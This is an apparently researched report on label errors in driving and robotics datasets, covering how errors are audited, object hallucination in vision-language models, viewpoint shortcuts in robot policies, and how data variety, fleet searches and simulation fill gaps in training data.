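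| One extra box in an image | 0.560 | 0.587 |
| Box missing | 0.593 | 0.518 |
| Shifted, extra and missing boxes together | 0.457 | 0.317 |

Removing half of all boxes lowered the score by only 0.11 points, whereas wrong classes lowered it by more than twice as much. Extra boxes look harmless partly because there were few of them. KITTI has about five labelled objects per image, so in the 50% column an average image has about 2.6 missing boxes but only half an extra one. The score was also better with more extra boxes than with fewer, which suggests that differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance.

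The ranking of label errors by harm differs in other experiments. *Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets* (2022) also found wrong classes most harmful, followed by extra boxes and then missing ones. On KITTI, *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) found that errors in classes and boxes did similar damage. For tiny objects in aerial photographs, *Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise* (2024) found that misplacing 30% of boxes cut accuracy by nearly half, while missing or extra labels at rates of up to 60% lowered it by less than two points.

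Random label errors also do harm once there are enough of them. *Exploring Single Domain Generalization of LiDAR-based Semantic Segmentation under Imperfect Labels* (2025) tested a model that assigns a class to every laser point. Wrong labels on 2% to 5% of points made little difference, but wrong labels on 10% cut the model's score from 58 to 33.

Average precision makes missing labels look less serious than they are, because it depends on how the detector ranks its boxes, not on the scores themselves. If annotators forget half of all pedestrians at random, every pedestrian's score falls towards 0.5, but pedestrians still rank above shadows. A car whose software discards boxes below 0.6 would then miss most of them. Engineers could fix this by lowering the threshold, but the fix would be harder if the annotators had skipped only distant pedestrians, because the detector would rank those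 alongside real background.

Average precision also doesn't separate false detections from misses. An experiment by the annotation company Kognic, *Why more training data cannot make up for poor annotations*, comes closer because it counts detections. Two professional teams labelled the same 3,000 road images, but only one had training in the task and its guidelines. The untrained team drew 20% fewer boxes, mostly because it left out small, distant objects. A detector trained on that team's labels found 14% fewer objects in new images than one trained on the other team's labels. It also detected some objects that the other detector didn't, and these resembled the objects that only the untrained team had labelled.

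Kognic then tested each detector on held-back labels from the team that had labeled its training data. The scores were almost identical, at 39.4 for the trained team and 39.3 for the untrained team. Random omissions would have made the untrained team's labels harder to predict, so that team's errors must have followed a pattern. Kognic sells careful annotation and has an interest in this result, but the test is sensible. It also shows why more data from the untrained team would not have helped.

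Chadwick and Newman adapted a training method in which two networks train side by side, and each skips the examples that the other fits worst, since these are the most likely to have wrong labels. With the combined random errors at 50%, this raised the score from 0.317 to 0.605. With the automatic labels, it raised the score, measured against human labels, only from 0.302 to 0.327. An automatic labeller repeats its mistakes, so they become part of the general pattern in the data and don't stand out as random errors do.

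Wrong instructions have a similar effect on robots. Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, swapped the instructions on 30% of simulated recordings. They then put the trained robot in a familiar scene but asked for a different object from the usual one. It grasped the right object in 28.3% of trials and the usual one in 40.3%. After an automatic audit removed suspicious recordings, it grasped the right object in 41.4% of trials and the usual one in 14.3%. The audit did not improve results in the ordinary version of the test, where the robot could guess the task from the scene.

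### How many labels are wrong?

Roboflow, a company that sells computer vision tools, checked 15,000 images in a Udacity dataset that thousands of students were using to build a self-driving car. It found problems in 4,986 of the images, including hundreds of unlabelled pedestrians.

Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, searched for unlabeled objects more systematically. Their program, Fixy, first learns from existing labels how large objects of each class usually are and how fast they move. It then runs a lidar detector on each scene, links the detector's boxes from frame to frame, and keeps the tracks that have no human label. Fixy ranks these tracks by how plausible their sizes and speeds are. A truck whose volume stays near 45 cubic metres while it moves at a steady 2 metres per second ranks high,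 and an object that keeps changing size ranks low. A person then checks the highest-ranked tracks.

The researchers applied Fixy to 46 scenes from the Lyft Level 5 dataset and to their own organisation's data, both labelled by professional companies. They found unlabelled objects in 32 of the Lyft scenes (70%). In one 15-second scene from their own data, an exhaustive search found 24 unlabelled objects, 18 of which Fixy had ranked among its top ten suspects per class. Fixy also found a motorcycle that the organisation's auditors had missed because it was in view for less than a second.

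One missing car is enough to count a whole scene as mislabelled, so the share of scenes with errors is a poor guide to the share of objects with errors. More recent audits count objects. In 1,497 KITTI images with 896 labelled pedestrians, Penquitt and colleagues found that at least 18% of pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. The figure is based on 97 pedestrians without a box and 109 with a badly placed one, all at least 25 pixels tall. It excludes areas that KITTI's makers marked "don't care" because they contain unlabelled objects.

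The 2026 audit by Penquitt and colleagues covered more classes and datasets. The table gives the errors as a percentage of the original number of labels. "Large and clear" means objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class was at least 80% certain after many people had judged it.

| Fault | KITTI, all objects | KITTI, large and clear | Cityscapes, all objects | Cityscapes, large and clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
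| Missing box | 57.4% | 2.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| Misplaced box | 18.1% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| Wrong class | 2.6% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Most of KITTI's missing objects are small, unclear or in "don't care" areas, so the 57.4% figure partly reflects a difference in labeling rules. The paper calls missing boxes the main error in all four datasets it examined. Among large, clear objects, however, misplaced boxes were more common than missing ones in every dataset except Cityscapes.

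Detectors seem to learn these rules too. YOLOv8-L, trained on KITTI's original labels, scored 74.7 against those labels and 26.7 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, which had no special training on KITTI, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 because some detections that the original labels counted as false were real objects. A test set with the same gaps as the training set would have hidden both changes in score.

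For robot data, there is only a rough upper limit on the share of wrong labels. *ManipBench* (2025) discarded 51 of 450 recordings (11%) from the Bridge-V2 collection while preparing a test, because the description didn't match the video or the task wasn't of the type needed.

### How to find the errors

One way to check labels is to have several people label the same images and measure how often they agree. Raw agreement can mislead when most objects belong to one class. Suppose two annotators each call 90% of vehicles "car" and 10% "van", and agree on 85% of them. By chance alone they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (85 − 82) / (100 − 82) = 0.17, which is poor. Even perfect agreement doesn't prove that labels are right, since annotators with the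 same habits will leave out the same objects.

Another check compares the labels with a model's output. *ObjectLab* (Tkachenko, Thyagarajan and Mueller, 2023) uses a trained detector to flag overlooked objects, badly placed boxes and wrong classes. Such methods did much worse on real errors than on artificial ones. In the 2026 audit, none of three specialised methods, including ObjectLab, beat simply listing the detector's unmatched boxes in order of confidence. On KITTI, this list at its best cut-off contained 62% of the label errors, and 57% of its entries were real errors. On Cityscapes, the figures were 44% and 28%.

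A detector used to audit labels cannot flag an object that it doesn't detect. In the audit of KITTI's pedestrians, the automatic methods missed up to 66% of the errors for this reason. A detector trained on the same faulty labels will tend to overlook the same objects as the annotators, so a detector trained on different data is better for auditing.

Checks over time and between sensors depend less on any single model. A car can't vanish for one frame or jump sideways, so a gap or jump in its boxes suggests a labeling error. Justo Miro and colleagues shift each laser point to account for when it was measured, then correct the boxes by looking for a path that fits the points and that a real vehicle could drive. Engineers can also project lidar boxes into the camera image and check whether the boxes land on the objects. In a similar check for robots, Holk and colleagues compare each recording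 with the most similar ones, separately for each camera and for the arm's movements, and flag it if the combined evidence contradicts the instruction.

After finding an error, engineers can delete the example or correct it. In tests on a real robot, Holk and colleagues raised the success rate from 74% to 79% by deleting suspicious recordings, and to 90% by correcting their instructions. Deletion also removed useful examples of how to move, and the robot became worse at putting objects down. But careless correction can make labels worse. In the KITTI pedestrian audit, the cheapest way of checking boxes, asking 11 people a single question, introduced more errors than it removed.

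### Estimating an error rate from a sample

These methods pick out the most suspicious labels, so none of them gives an overall error rate. Estimating that rate requires a random sample. Suppose a company has 40,000 boxes and experts check 400 drawn at random. If they find 24 with the wrong class or a bad position, the estimated error rate is 24 / 400 = 6%, or about 2,400 boxes in the whole dataset.

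Another sample would give a slightly different number. The Wilson interval, which both KITTI audits also use, gives a range for the true rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.06 and n = 400, the range is 4.1% to 8.8%, or roughly 1,600 to 3,500 faulty boxes. Halving its width would take about four times as many checks.

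The formula assumes that the boxes are independent, but errors cluster within images. In Kognic's experiment, the untrained team skipped a whole car park in one image, which accounted for most of the 91 boxes missing from it. If the 400 boxes came from 50 images with eight boxes each, and errors within an image had a correlation of 0.2, the sample would be equivalent to only 400 / (1 + 7 × 0.2) ≈ 167 independent boxes. The range would widen to 3.3% to 10.7%. It is therefore better to check a few boxes in each of many images than many boxes in each of a few.

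Rechecking boxes also can't reveal objects that never had one, so experts have to search whole images for those. Penquitt and colleagues did this with 600 random KITTI images and estimated that the original labels missed 41.5% of all visible objects, give or take 1.3 points. That margin is about what you would get by treating every object as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

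## Do robots that follow language instructions misread scenes because their training scenes were too alike?

A robot can learn from correctly labelled recordings and still ignore its instructions. Suppose every recording from the left-hand camera shows it picking up a tissue bag, and every recording from the right-hand camera shows it picking up a snack bag. The camera position then predicts the movement perfectly, so the robot may fetch the tissue bag whenever the left-hand camera is running, even when told to fetch the snack bag. The language models inside such robots also tend to mention objects that are usual in a scene even when those objects are missing.

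### From a picture to a sentence or a movement

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. *HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual parts. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and a projector converts these into the form a language model uses for words. The language model then writes the answer one word at a time, basing each word on the image, the question and the words already written.

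A vision-language-action model outputs movements instead of text. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two common designs. Some models divide movement into standard steps and output them one after another, like words. Others use diffusion, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a smooth path. The robot carries out the movement, takes a new picture and runs the model again.

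A policy is the learned rule that maps a picture and an instruction to the robot's next movement. Engineers usually train it to reproduce recordings of people steering the robot. The training loss measures only how well the policy's movements match the recorded ones, so a policy that uses the background to get them right scores as well as one that uses the instruction.

### The fork beside the plate

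If forks lie beside most plates in the training pictures, a model may report a fork that is absent. Suppose 90% of training pictures with a plate also show a fork, and a blurred patch of tablecloth is three times as likely to appear without a fork as with one. The patch lowers the odds of a fork from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, so an ideal model trained on these pictures reports a fork with 75% confidence. In a home where only half the plates have forks, the correct confidence would be 25%. Text adds to the effect, because "fork" is a likely word after "a plate and a", whatever the picture shows.

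*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) introduced CHAIR, a score for such errors. One version measures the share of objects named in a caption that are not in the image. In *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that about 10% of captions from leading models named at least one absent object. For VinVL, that share rose from 10% on familiar kinds of picture to 21% on unfamiliar ones. For BLIP, which had learned from about twenty times as many captioned images, it rose only from 9% to 10.5%, although the two models also differ in design. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) made the test harder by asking about absent objects that often appear with the ones in the picture.

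Models still report objects that aren't visible. Yang and colleagues covered up an object in a photograph until a detector no longer found it, then had a model describe the picture ten times. They kept the picture if at least five descriptions named the covered object. About 800 pictures met this criterion with every model they used for the selection. Typical errors were reporting a sink in a kitchen or a stop sign at a crossroads when it had been covered up.

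This selection makes the pictures useful for comparing models, but not for measuring how often such errors occur in ordinary use. A covered patch above a kitchen counter may also reasonably suggest a sink behind it. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) avoids that problem by selecting images that contain a dining table but no person, cup or bottle. The model it tested still often reported the missing things.

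### Driving questions without the picture

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested how vision-language models answer questions about driving scenes when the camera image is poor or missing. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 20,498 questions and answers. They tested 12 models on clean images, images degraded in 15 ways (such as by snow, water on the lens or a failed camera) and completely black images.

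Some of the multiple-choice questions asked how an object was moving. With three possible answers, guessing would score about 33%.

| Who answered | Correct with clean images | Correct with black images |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 50.0% | 50.0% |
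| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

The models could do well without an image because each question named the camera and gave the object's coordinates, which often make one direction more likely than another. Models can also score well by guessing when one answer is much more common than the others. In the dataset Xie and colleagues took their questions from, "going straight" was the answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's own next movement. They rebalanced the answers for DriveBench, but LLaVA-1.5 kept answering "going ahead" under every kind of image damage.

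GPT-4o scored 59% in both tests, so that score is no evidence that a model has used the image. It may still have used the images, since it may have answered different questions correctly in the two tests. Open questions were even less informative. GPT-4o's driving plans scored 75.8 out of 100 with clean images and 73.2 with black ones. Another language model marked the plans, and general advice such as keeping a safe distance sounds sensible in almost any scene.

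The models whose scores fell sharply may be safer, if some of their wrong answers were refusals. When told in the question that the image was damaged, most models became less accurate, partly because they began to reply that the image did not allow an answer. They could apparently recognise a bad image but seldom mentioned it unprompted. DriveBench tests how models answer questions rather than how they drive, and all these models date from 2024 or earlier.

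### Plans for objects that are not there

A household robot's plan can include an object that isn't in the scene. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must put knives in a dishwasher when the kitchen has no dishwasher. If its language model includes a dishwasher in the plan anyway, the robot may put the knives in an empty cupboard.

They tested 12 language models on 2,574 such mismatches in two simulated environments. Each model received an instruction and a list of the objects in the scene, and had to output goals such as "book on shelf". The researchers then altered the instruction or the list in four ways. The table shows, for the harder environment, the percentage of objects in the models' goals that were not on the list.

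| Model | No alteration | Absent object added to the instruction | Needed object removed | Objects renamed | All objects from an unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
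| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

The renaming test is the least convincing because it counts a hallucination when the list has "pail" and the model writes "bucket". That mismatch could stop a robot's software from finding the object, but the model has not misread the scene.

Co-occurrence seems to matter here too. When Chakraborty and colleagues removed both the washing machine and the soap from a laundry task, models tended to include the machine in their goals but not the soap. The researchers attribute this to how often laundry and washing machines appear together. The instruction could also be the reason, since a request to wash clothes implies a machine more strongly than soap.

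A plan without invented objects can still be wrong. One model, told to turn on a washing machine that was not there, turned on the shower. Another, asked to pick up and stroke an absent cat, chose a pair of trousers. Feedback that named the invented objects lowered the smaller Llama model's hallucination rate in unrelated scenes from 38.5% to 17.2%, but the model still made plans for impossible tasks.

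The object lists were complete and correct, so poor vision cannot explain these errors. A lack of variety in robot recordings cannot explain them either, because these were general-purpose language models. In a small extra test, three vision-language models received instructions that mentioned an absent object. They included the object in 32% to 47% of cases when given only an image of the scene, 30% to 41% when given only the object list, and 24% to 36% when given both.

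### Camera position in place of the instruction

Policies that directly control a robot's arm depend much more on robot recordings. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recordings that many such policies learn from. They focused on 27 of its sub-datasets, which different teams recorded separately.

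Each sub-dataset is very uniform. A laboratory can't easily change its room or camera position between recordings, and most sub-datasets contain fewer than ten tasks. The sub-datasets also have little in common. Only 165 of the 182,158 tasks appear in more than one.

A policy can therefore often use the background to identify which sub-dataset a picture resembles, and so which few tasks are likely. In a simulator, the researchers instructed three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one sub-dataset. All three moved to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in another sub-dataset.

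Xing and colleagues call this a shortcut, meaning that the policy relies on something that predicts the right movement in training but not elsewhere. They measure the opportunity for shortcuts with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let u stand for what should guide the robot, such as the instruction and the object's position, and v for what should not, such as the viewpoint. Suppose there are two equally large sub-datasets with no values of u or v in common, and that u and v vary independently within each. The viewpoint then always identifies the sub-dataset, which is one bit of information about the task. Dividing this bit by the average uncertainty in u and v gives

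link = 4 / (4 + C)

where C is the total variety, the sum of the entropies of u and v in both sub-datasets. With one object and one viewpoint in each, C is 0 and the link is 1, so the viewpoint fully determines the task. With four equally common objects and four viewpoints in each, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and the link falls to one third. The viewpoint still identifies the sub-dataset, but the policy now has to get most of what it needs from elsewhere.

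Sharing objects and viewpoints between sub-datasets weakens the link further. Xing and colleagues give an upper limit on its strength of 1 − C / (C + 4 − S), where S ranges from 0 (the sub-datasets share nothing) to 4 (they share everything). For C = 8, the limit is 0.2 when S is 2 and zero when S is 4.

As stated, this limit is too optimistic, because it counts a viewpoint as shared even if one sub-dataset hardly uses it. Suppose two sub-datasets of equal size contain the same two objects and two viewpoints. In one, 90% of recordings show the first object and, independently, 90% use the first viewpoint. In the other, both figures are 10%. The formula gives zero, yet in the combined data, 82% of recordings from the first viewpoint show the first object. Sub-datasets need to contain the same objects and viewpoints in similar proportions.

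*APT* (2026) shows why training does so little to correct a shortcut. If the picture leaves at most ε of uncertainty about the instruction, a policy that ignores the instruction can get within ε of the best possible training loss. In the two-bag example, ε is zero, so this policy can match the best possible loss. Training tends to produce it because using the picture alone is simpler.

### Experiments with viewpoints and objects

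Xing and colleagues tested their explanation in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The arm had to put a bowl on a plate. Each half of the training data paired its own set of bowl positions with its own range of viewpoints. They swapped these pairings in the test, so a policy that relied on the viewpoint would reach for the wrong place.

The researchers changed one property of the training data at a time. They widened the range of viewpoints in each half, moved the two ranges closer together, added bowl positions to each half, or interspersed the two halves' bowl positions. They tested three policies: MiniVLA, which was trained from scratch; π0, which had already been trained on large collections of robot data; and Diffusion Policy, which takes no instructions. More variety within each half and smaller differences between the halves generally made the policies rely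 less on viewpoint, and success rose from zero. But extra bowl positions did not help Diffusion Policy, probably because it had no instruction to indicate what mattered.

Extra variety can also make matters worse. When the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, so that each viewpoint identified a single task, MiniVLA's success in the swapped test fell to zero.

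They then repeated the test on a real robot with π0. The training data had 20 recordings of the tissue bag from the left-hand camera and 20 of the snack bag from the right-hand camera. Both bags were on the table in every recording. They ran ten trials for each swapped combination and compared two fixes.

| Training data | Reliance on the viewpoint (0 to 1) | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
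| Original recordings | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object, recorded from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With artificial views of each scene from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object appeared from both cameras, so the viewpoint alone no longer determined the task. Some of the improvement could come from having more recordings, since the comparison didn't test adding more of the original kind. But artificial views also helped considerably, and they required no new recordings.

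In another experiment, π0 learned to handle a banana in one scene and a watermelon in another, with a different camera and background. Editing the pictures so that each fruit also appeared in the other scene made the policy rely less on the surroundings. Xing and colleagues have not tested either kind of editing on the full collection or identified which shortcuts policies trained on it use most.

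Policies can also use words as shortcuts. In one set of tasks in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the red object was always at the bottom during training. When the researchers moved it to the top, the word "red" still made the arm move down. The policy used the instruction, but it had linked "red" to a movement instead of a colour.

### The standard test and altered versions

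LIBERO's test can hide shortcuts because its scenes are almost the same as those in training. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *LIBERO-PRO* that the objects' positions differ by too little for a person to see. Fei and colleagues built a version of the test that changes one aspect of the scene at a time and tested ten policies on it. The table gives the success rates of five of them in per cent.

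| Policy | Standard test | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Instruction reworded | Objects added or moved | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 31.6 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 77.1 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 72.3 | 92.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 70.4 | 78.5 |
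| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 34.3 | 80.0 |

Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues describe as modest are large. They moved the camera by up to 75 degrees around the scene, or to twice its original distance. A drop in success after a change like that is less surprising than a drop after a small shift of the target.

Zhou and colleagues found that moving the target object slightly could make a policy fail. Success rates for OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the object had moved by more than 0.2 of the simulator's distance units, while a newer policy, π0.5, tolerated shifts of about 0.4. The arm typically reached for the place where the object had been in training. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood, a movement that counts as a hallucination in the sense used here.

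Fei and colleagues showed that a policy may lose little from rewording because it largely ignores the instruction. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success hardly changed in one group of tasks and dropped significantly only in tasks with many steps. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup in a familiar scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually went for the original object. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that a policy fetched the salad dressing when the instruction was "xxx". Policies differ in how much they ignore instructions. OpenVLA lost nearly 50 points when the wording changed, so it must have been using the words in some way.

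More varied training data reduced some of these weaknesses. Fei and colleagues trained one version of OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 recordings with altered scenes. Its overall success rate on their test rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. With a moved camera, the rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a different starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The extra scenes came from the same automatic process as the test, so the results don't show how the policy would handle kinds of change that process doesn't produce.

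Models from 2026 do much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a policy built around a world model. It succeeded in 98.2% of standard tests and 87.8% of altered ones, where π0.5 reached 85.7%. It also succeeded in 96.2% of tests in which the arm started in a different pose, a change that made most earlier policies fail. The policy was trained only on LIBERO's official demonstrations, so this robustness cannot come from extra recordings of altered scenes. New viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects remain difficult. Its 91.2% success rate on reworded instructions is limited evidence that it follows language, because rewording leaves the task unchanged and a policy that ignored the words could still do well.

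### Language habits, weak vision or robot data?

Language habits could explain many of these errors, whatever the robot recordings contain. In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed LLaVA-1.5 a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs, and it produced "seven" both with and without the picture. More generally, they compared the model's word probabilities with those of its language model working without the image. The two were much closer when the model hallucinated than when it answered correctly. Their remedy boosts words the image makes more likely and suppresses those the text alone would suggest. It raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions about whether objects were present by up to 6.45 points without retraining, so the model must already have had some of the visual information it needed.

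Their other main argument is weaker. They took the questions that LLaVA-1.5 got wrong and found that its vision encoder, used alone, got 83% of them right. But the precision and recall they report imply that about 82% of those questions had the same right answer, so a program that always gave that answer would have done almost as well.

The model's attention, a measure of how strongly each word draws on the image, doesn't settle the question either. Invented objects do get less attention overall, as researchers often assume, but Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) found in *HaloProbe* that this is largely because they come later in a description, where attention to the image is lower for every word. At the same position, invented objects often got as much attention as real ones, or more.

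Weak vision contributes to hallucination. Dai and colleagues compared two image encoders of nearly the same size, one of which divided images into smaller patches. With smaller patches, the share of captions containing an invented object fell from 17.9% to 14.7%. On unfamiliar pictures, it fell from 46.8% to 42.3%.

Neither explanation accounts for the viewpoint shortcuts. Xing and colleagues kept the model the same and made the shortcut appear or disappear by changing only how the training data combined viewpoints with tasks. The shortcut also appeared in Diffusion Policy, which has no language model. Robot data therefore best explains why an arm follows the camera position. The invented objects in household plans, however, came from language models trained on text, so more varied robot recordings would probably do little to prevent errors like the missing dishwasher.

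A wrist camera can help a robot policy cope when the main camera is moved. In that situation, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of trials with a wrist camera and in 16.8% without one. The wrist camera travels with the gripper, so its view of the target stays much the same wherever the main camera is. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials.

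## Can new, simulated or generated scenarios close the gaps?

Recordings of a third object were enough to stop one robot arm from relying on the camera position. The training data for a household robot or a robotaxi has far more gaps. Engineers can record in new places, search old recordings for rare scenes, build scenes in a simulator or generate video with a neural network. The last two methods are cheap and can produce almost unlimited data, but the network that generates the video can also hallucinate.

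### Variety or volume?

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measures how a robot's performance depends on the number of places, objects and demonstrations in its training data. The researchers used a hand-held gripper to record more than 40,000 demonstrations, mostly of pouring water into a mug and putting a computer mouse on its mat. They trained copies of Diffusion Policy on different subsets and ran more than 15,000 trials on a real robot, always in places or with objects that were missing from the training data. Testers gave points for each step of a task, and the researchers converted these points to a score between 0 and 1.

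With eight training objects, the robot scored above 0.8 on unfamiliar objects in the same room, and with 32 it scored above 0.9. Unfamiliar places were harder. The researchers then recorded demonstrations in 32 places, with a different object in each. The score levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per place, whether they used 8, 16 or all 32 places. Beyond that, adding places still helped, while adding demonstrations in the same places hardly did.

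The shortfall from a perfect score followed a rough power law:

1 − score = b × N^(−a)

Here N is the number of places, each with its own object, and the researchers chose a and b to fit the results. For the mouse task, the score was 0.933 with 32 places, and the fitted curve predicts 0.99 with 1,191. Those two figures imply that a is about 0.5, so halving the shortfall takes roughly four times as many places. The last gains therefore take far more places than the first, which matters more for a car than for a robot that tidies desks. The researchers fitted the curve to only six data points, all with far fewer than 1,191 places.

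Four people then spent one afternoon recording 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. In eight new places, the robot succeeded in 87.5% of trials at folding towels and 90% at unplugging the charger, although the results varied a lot from place to place. Besides varied demonstrations, the policy needed a vision network that had already learned from a large image collection. When the researchers trained that network from scratch, the score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

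*π0.5* (2025) extends the comparison to household chores. The researchers trained versions of a policy, also called π0.5, on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations and had robots put away dishes and laundry in unfamiliar rooms. Each version learned from the same number of distinct samples, so the amount of data could not explain the differences. Performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the version trained on 104 did about as well as one trained in the test rooms. However, both had previously learned from other robots, other tasks and web images, and both did much worse without that earlier training.

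*MolmoB0T* (2026) seems to contradict this. The researchers taught a robot arm to pick up objects using only simulated demonstrations. Performance improved steadily when they raised the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 50,000 while keeping 5,000 simulated environments. It hardly changed when they added environments but kept the number of demonstrations at 50,000.

The studies may cover different ranges of demonstrations per environment. Across 5,000 environments, 10,000 demonstrations is two per environment and 50,000 is ten, well short of the 50 at which extra demonstrations stopped helping in the 2024 experiments. Each simulated environment also had several rooms, so even the smaller sets may have been varied enough. The real-world part of the test was small, with five attempts at each of six objects in one room.

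*Geometric Entropy* (2026) describes an inverted U, in which more varied movements in the demonstrations first help a robot learn and then hinder it. A likely reason is that when demonstrations take twenty different routes to the same cup, the robot sees few examples of each. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) still calls the advantage of diverse data over a larger volume of data the most consistent finding in robot learning, but notes that controlled studies are rare.

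### Searching a fleet's recordings

A company with cars on the road can choose which kinds of new examples to collect. If a car mispredicts the path of a towed pickup, as two Waymo cars did in Phoenix, engineers can search the fleet's recordings for other vehicles that trailed at an angle. Annotators label the paths those vehicles actually took, and the engineers retrain the forecasting model on the old and new examples together. They then test it on the original scene, on similar scenes kept out of training, and on ordinary traffic, because the new examples may have made its other predictions worse. The company sends the updated software to its cars, and engineers start looking for failures again.

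Finding rare events is the hardest part, because almost all driving is uneventful. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo built a public dataset of such events. Waymo's software had already labelled the company's recordings with map details and the positions, tracks and predicted paths of objects. The researchers wrote rules that searched these labels for situations such as a cyclist losing control, an animal on the road or an oncoming vehicle cutting across the car's path. They also used Gemini, a language model that accepts images, to look for specific unusual objects.

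In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. People then reviewed the results and kept 30% of them, which left roughly 0.03% of the original distance. The finished dataset has 4,021 clips in 11 categories, and 2,037 of the clips are for training. Each clip lasts 20 seconds, which would make the total about 22 hours, but Xu and colleagues give it as about 12.

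The labels describe good driving instead of objects. For each clip, a person finds the moment when the rare event becomes visible and the car has to react. A model proposes up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, and software usually narrows them to fewer than 12. Raters pick three and score them from 0 to 10, taking off two points for a fault such as a near miss and one for needless braking. A new driving model scores well if its planned path stays close to one that the raters scored highly.

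Training on the clips raised a simple driving model's score only from 7.14 to 7.22, and giving the model more cameras raised the score by the same amount again. Two thousand clips may be too few to make a large difference. The scoring is also lenient, since no plan can get less than 4 and a path near a highly rated one gets full marks. The score measures plans, so it doesn't show whether the model became better at recognising anything.

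The search rules depend on what Waymo's software detected at the time, so a rule for cyclists who lose control cannot find a cyclist the software missed. Gemini may find that cyclist, but only if somebody thinks to ask for fallen cyclists.

Companies can also overlook failures that nobody recorded. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that the recorded cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses are probably a small part of the total, because many districts have no enforcement cameras on their buses. He adds that the public had twice heard that the problem was solved while it continued. The final test is therefore at least as important as the new training data.

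Even a huge fleet records few examples of rare situations. According to Waymo (2026), its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026. A situation that arises once in ten million miles would have come up about 20 times in that distance, and probably never at night in the rain.

### Simulated scenes

A simulator builds a scene from 3D models and calculates what a camera or lidar would record. Its labels are exact because the software placed every object. Engineers can also add as many wheelchair users or tow trucks as they want.

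Simulated images don't look quite like real ones. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) traces this synthetic-to-real gap to differences in object appearance, sensors, backgrounds and scene layout. A detector might learn to recognise cars by their spotless paint and pedestrians by their sharp outlines, which works only in the simulator. A common remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulated scenes at random. If lighting and paint differ in every scene, the detector cannot rely on them, and it may treat a real street as one more variation. *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025) cites several studies in which this helped.

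*MolmoB0T* varied lights, textures, friction, camera positions and the arm's starting pose across 1.7 million simulated demonstrations. The demonstrations also included failed grasps followed by new attempts, so that the robot would learn to recover. The best policy, trained without recordings from real robots, succeeded in 79.2% of 120 trials in real rooms, compared with 39.2% for π0.5, which had learned from real demonstrations.

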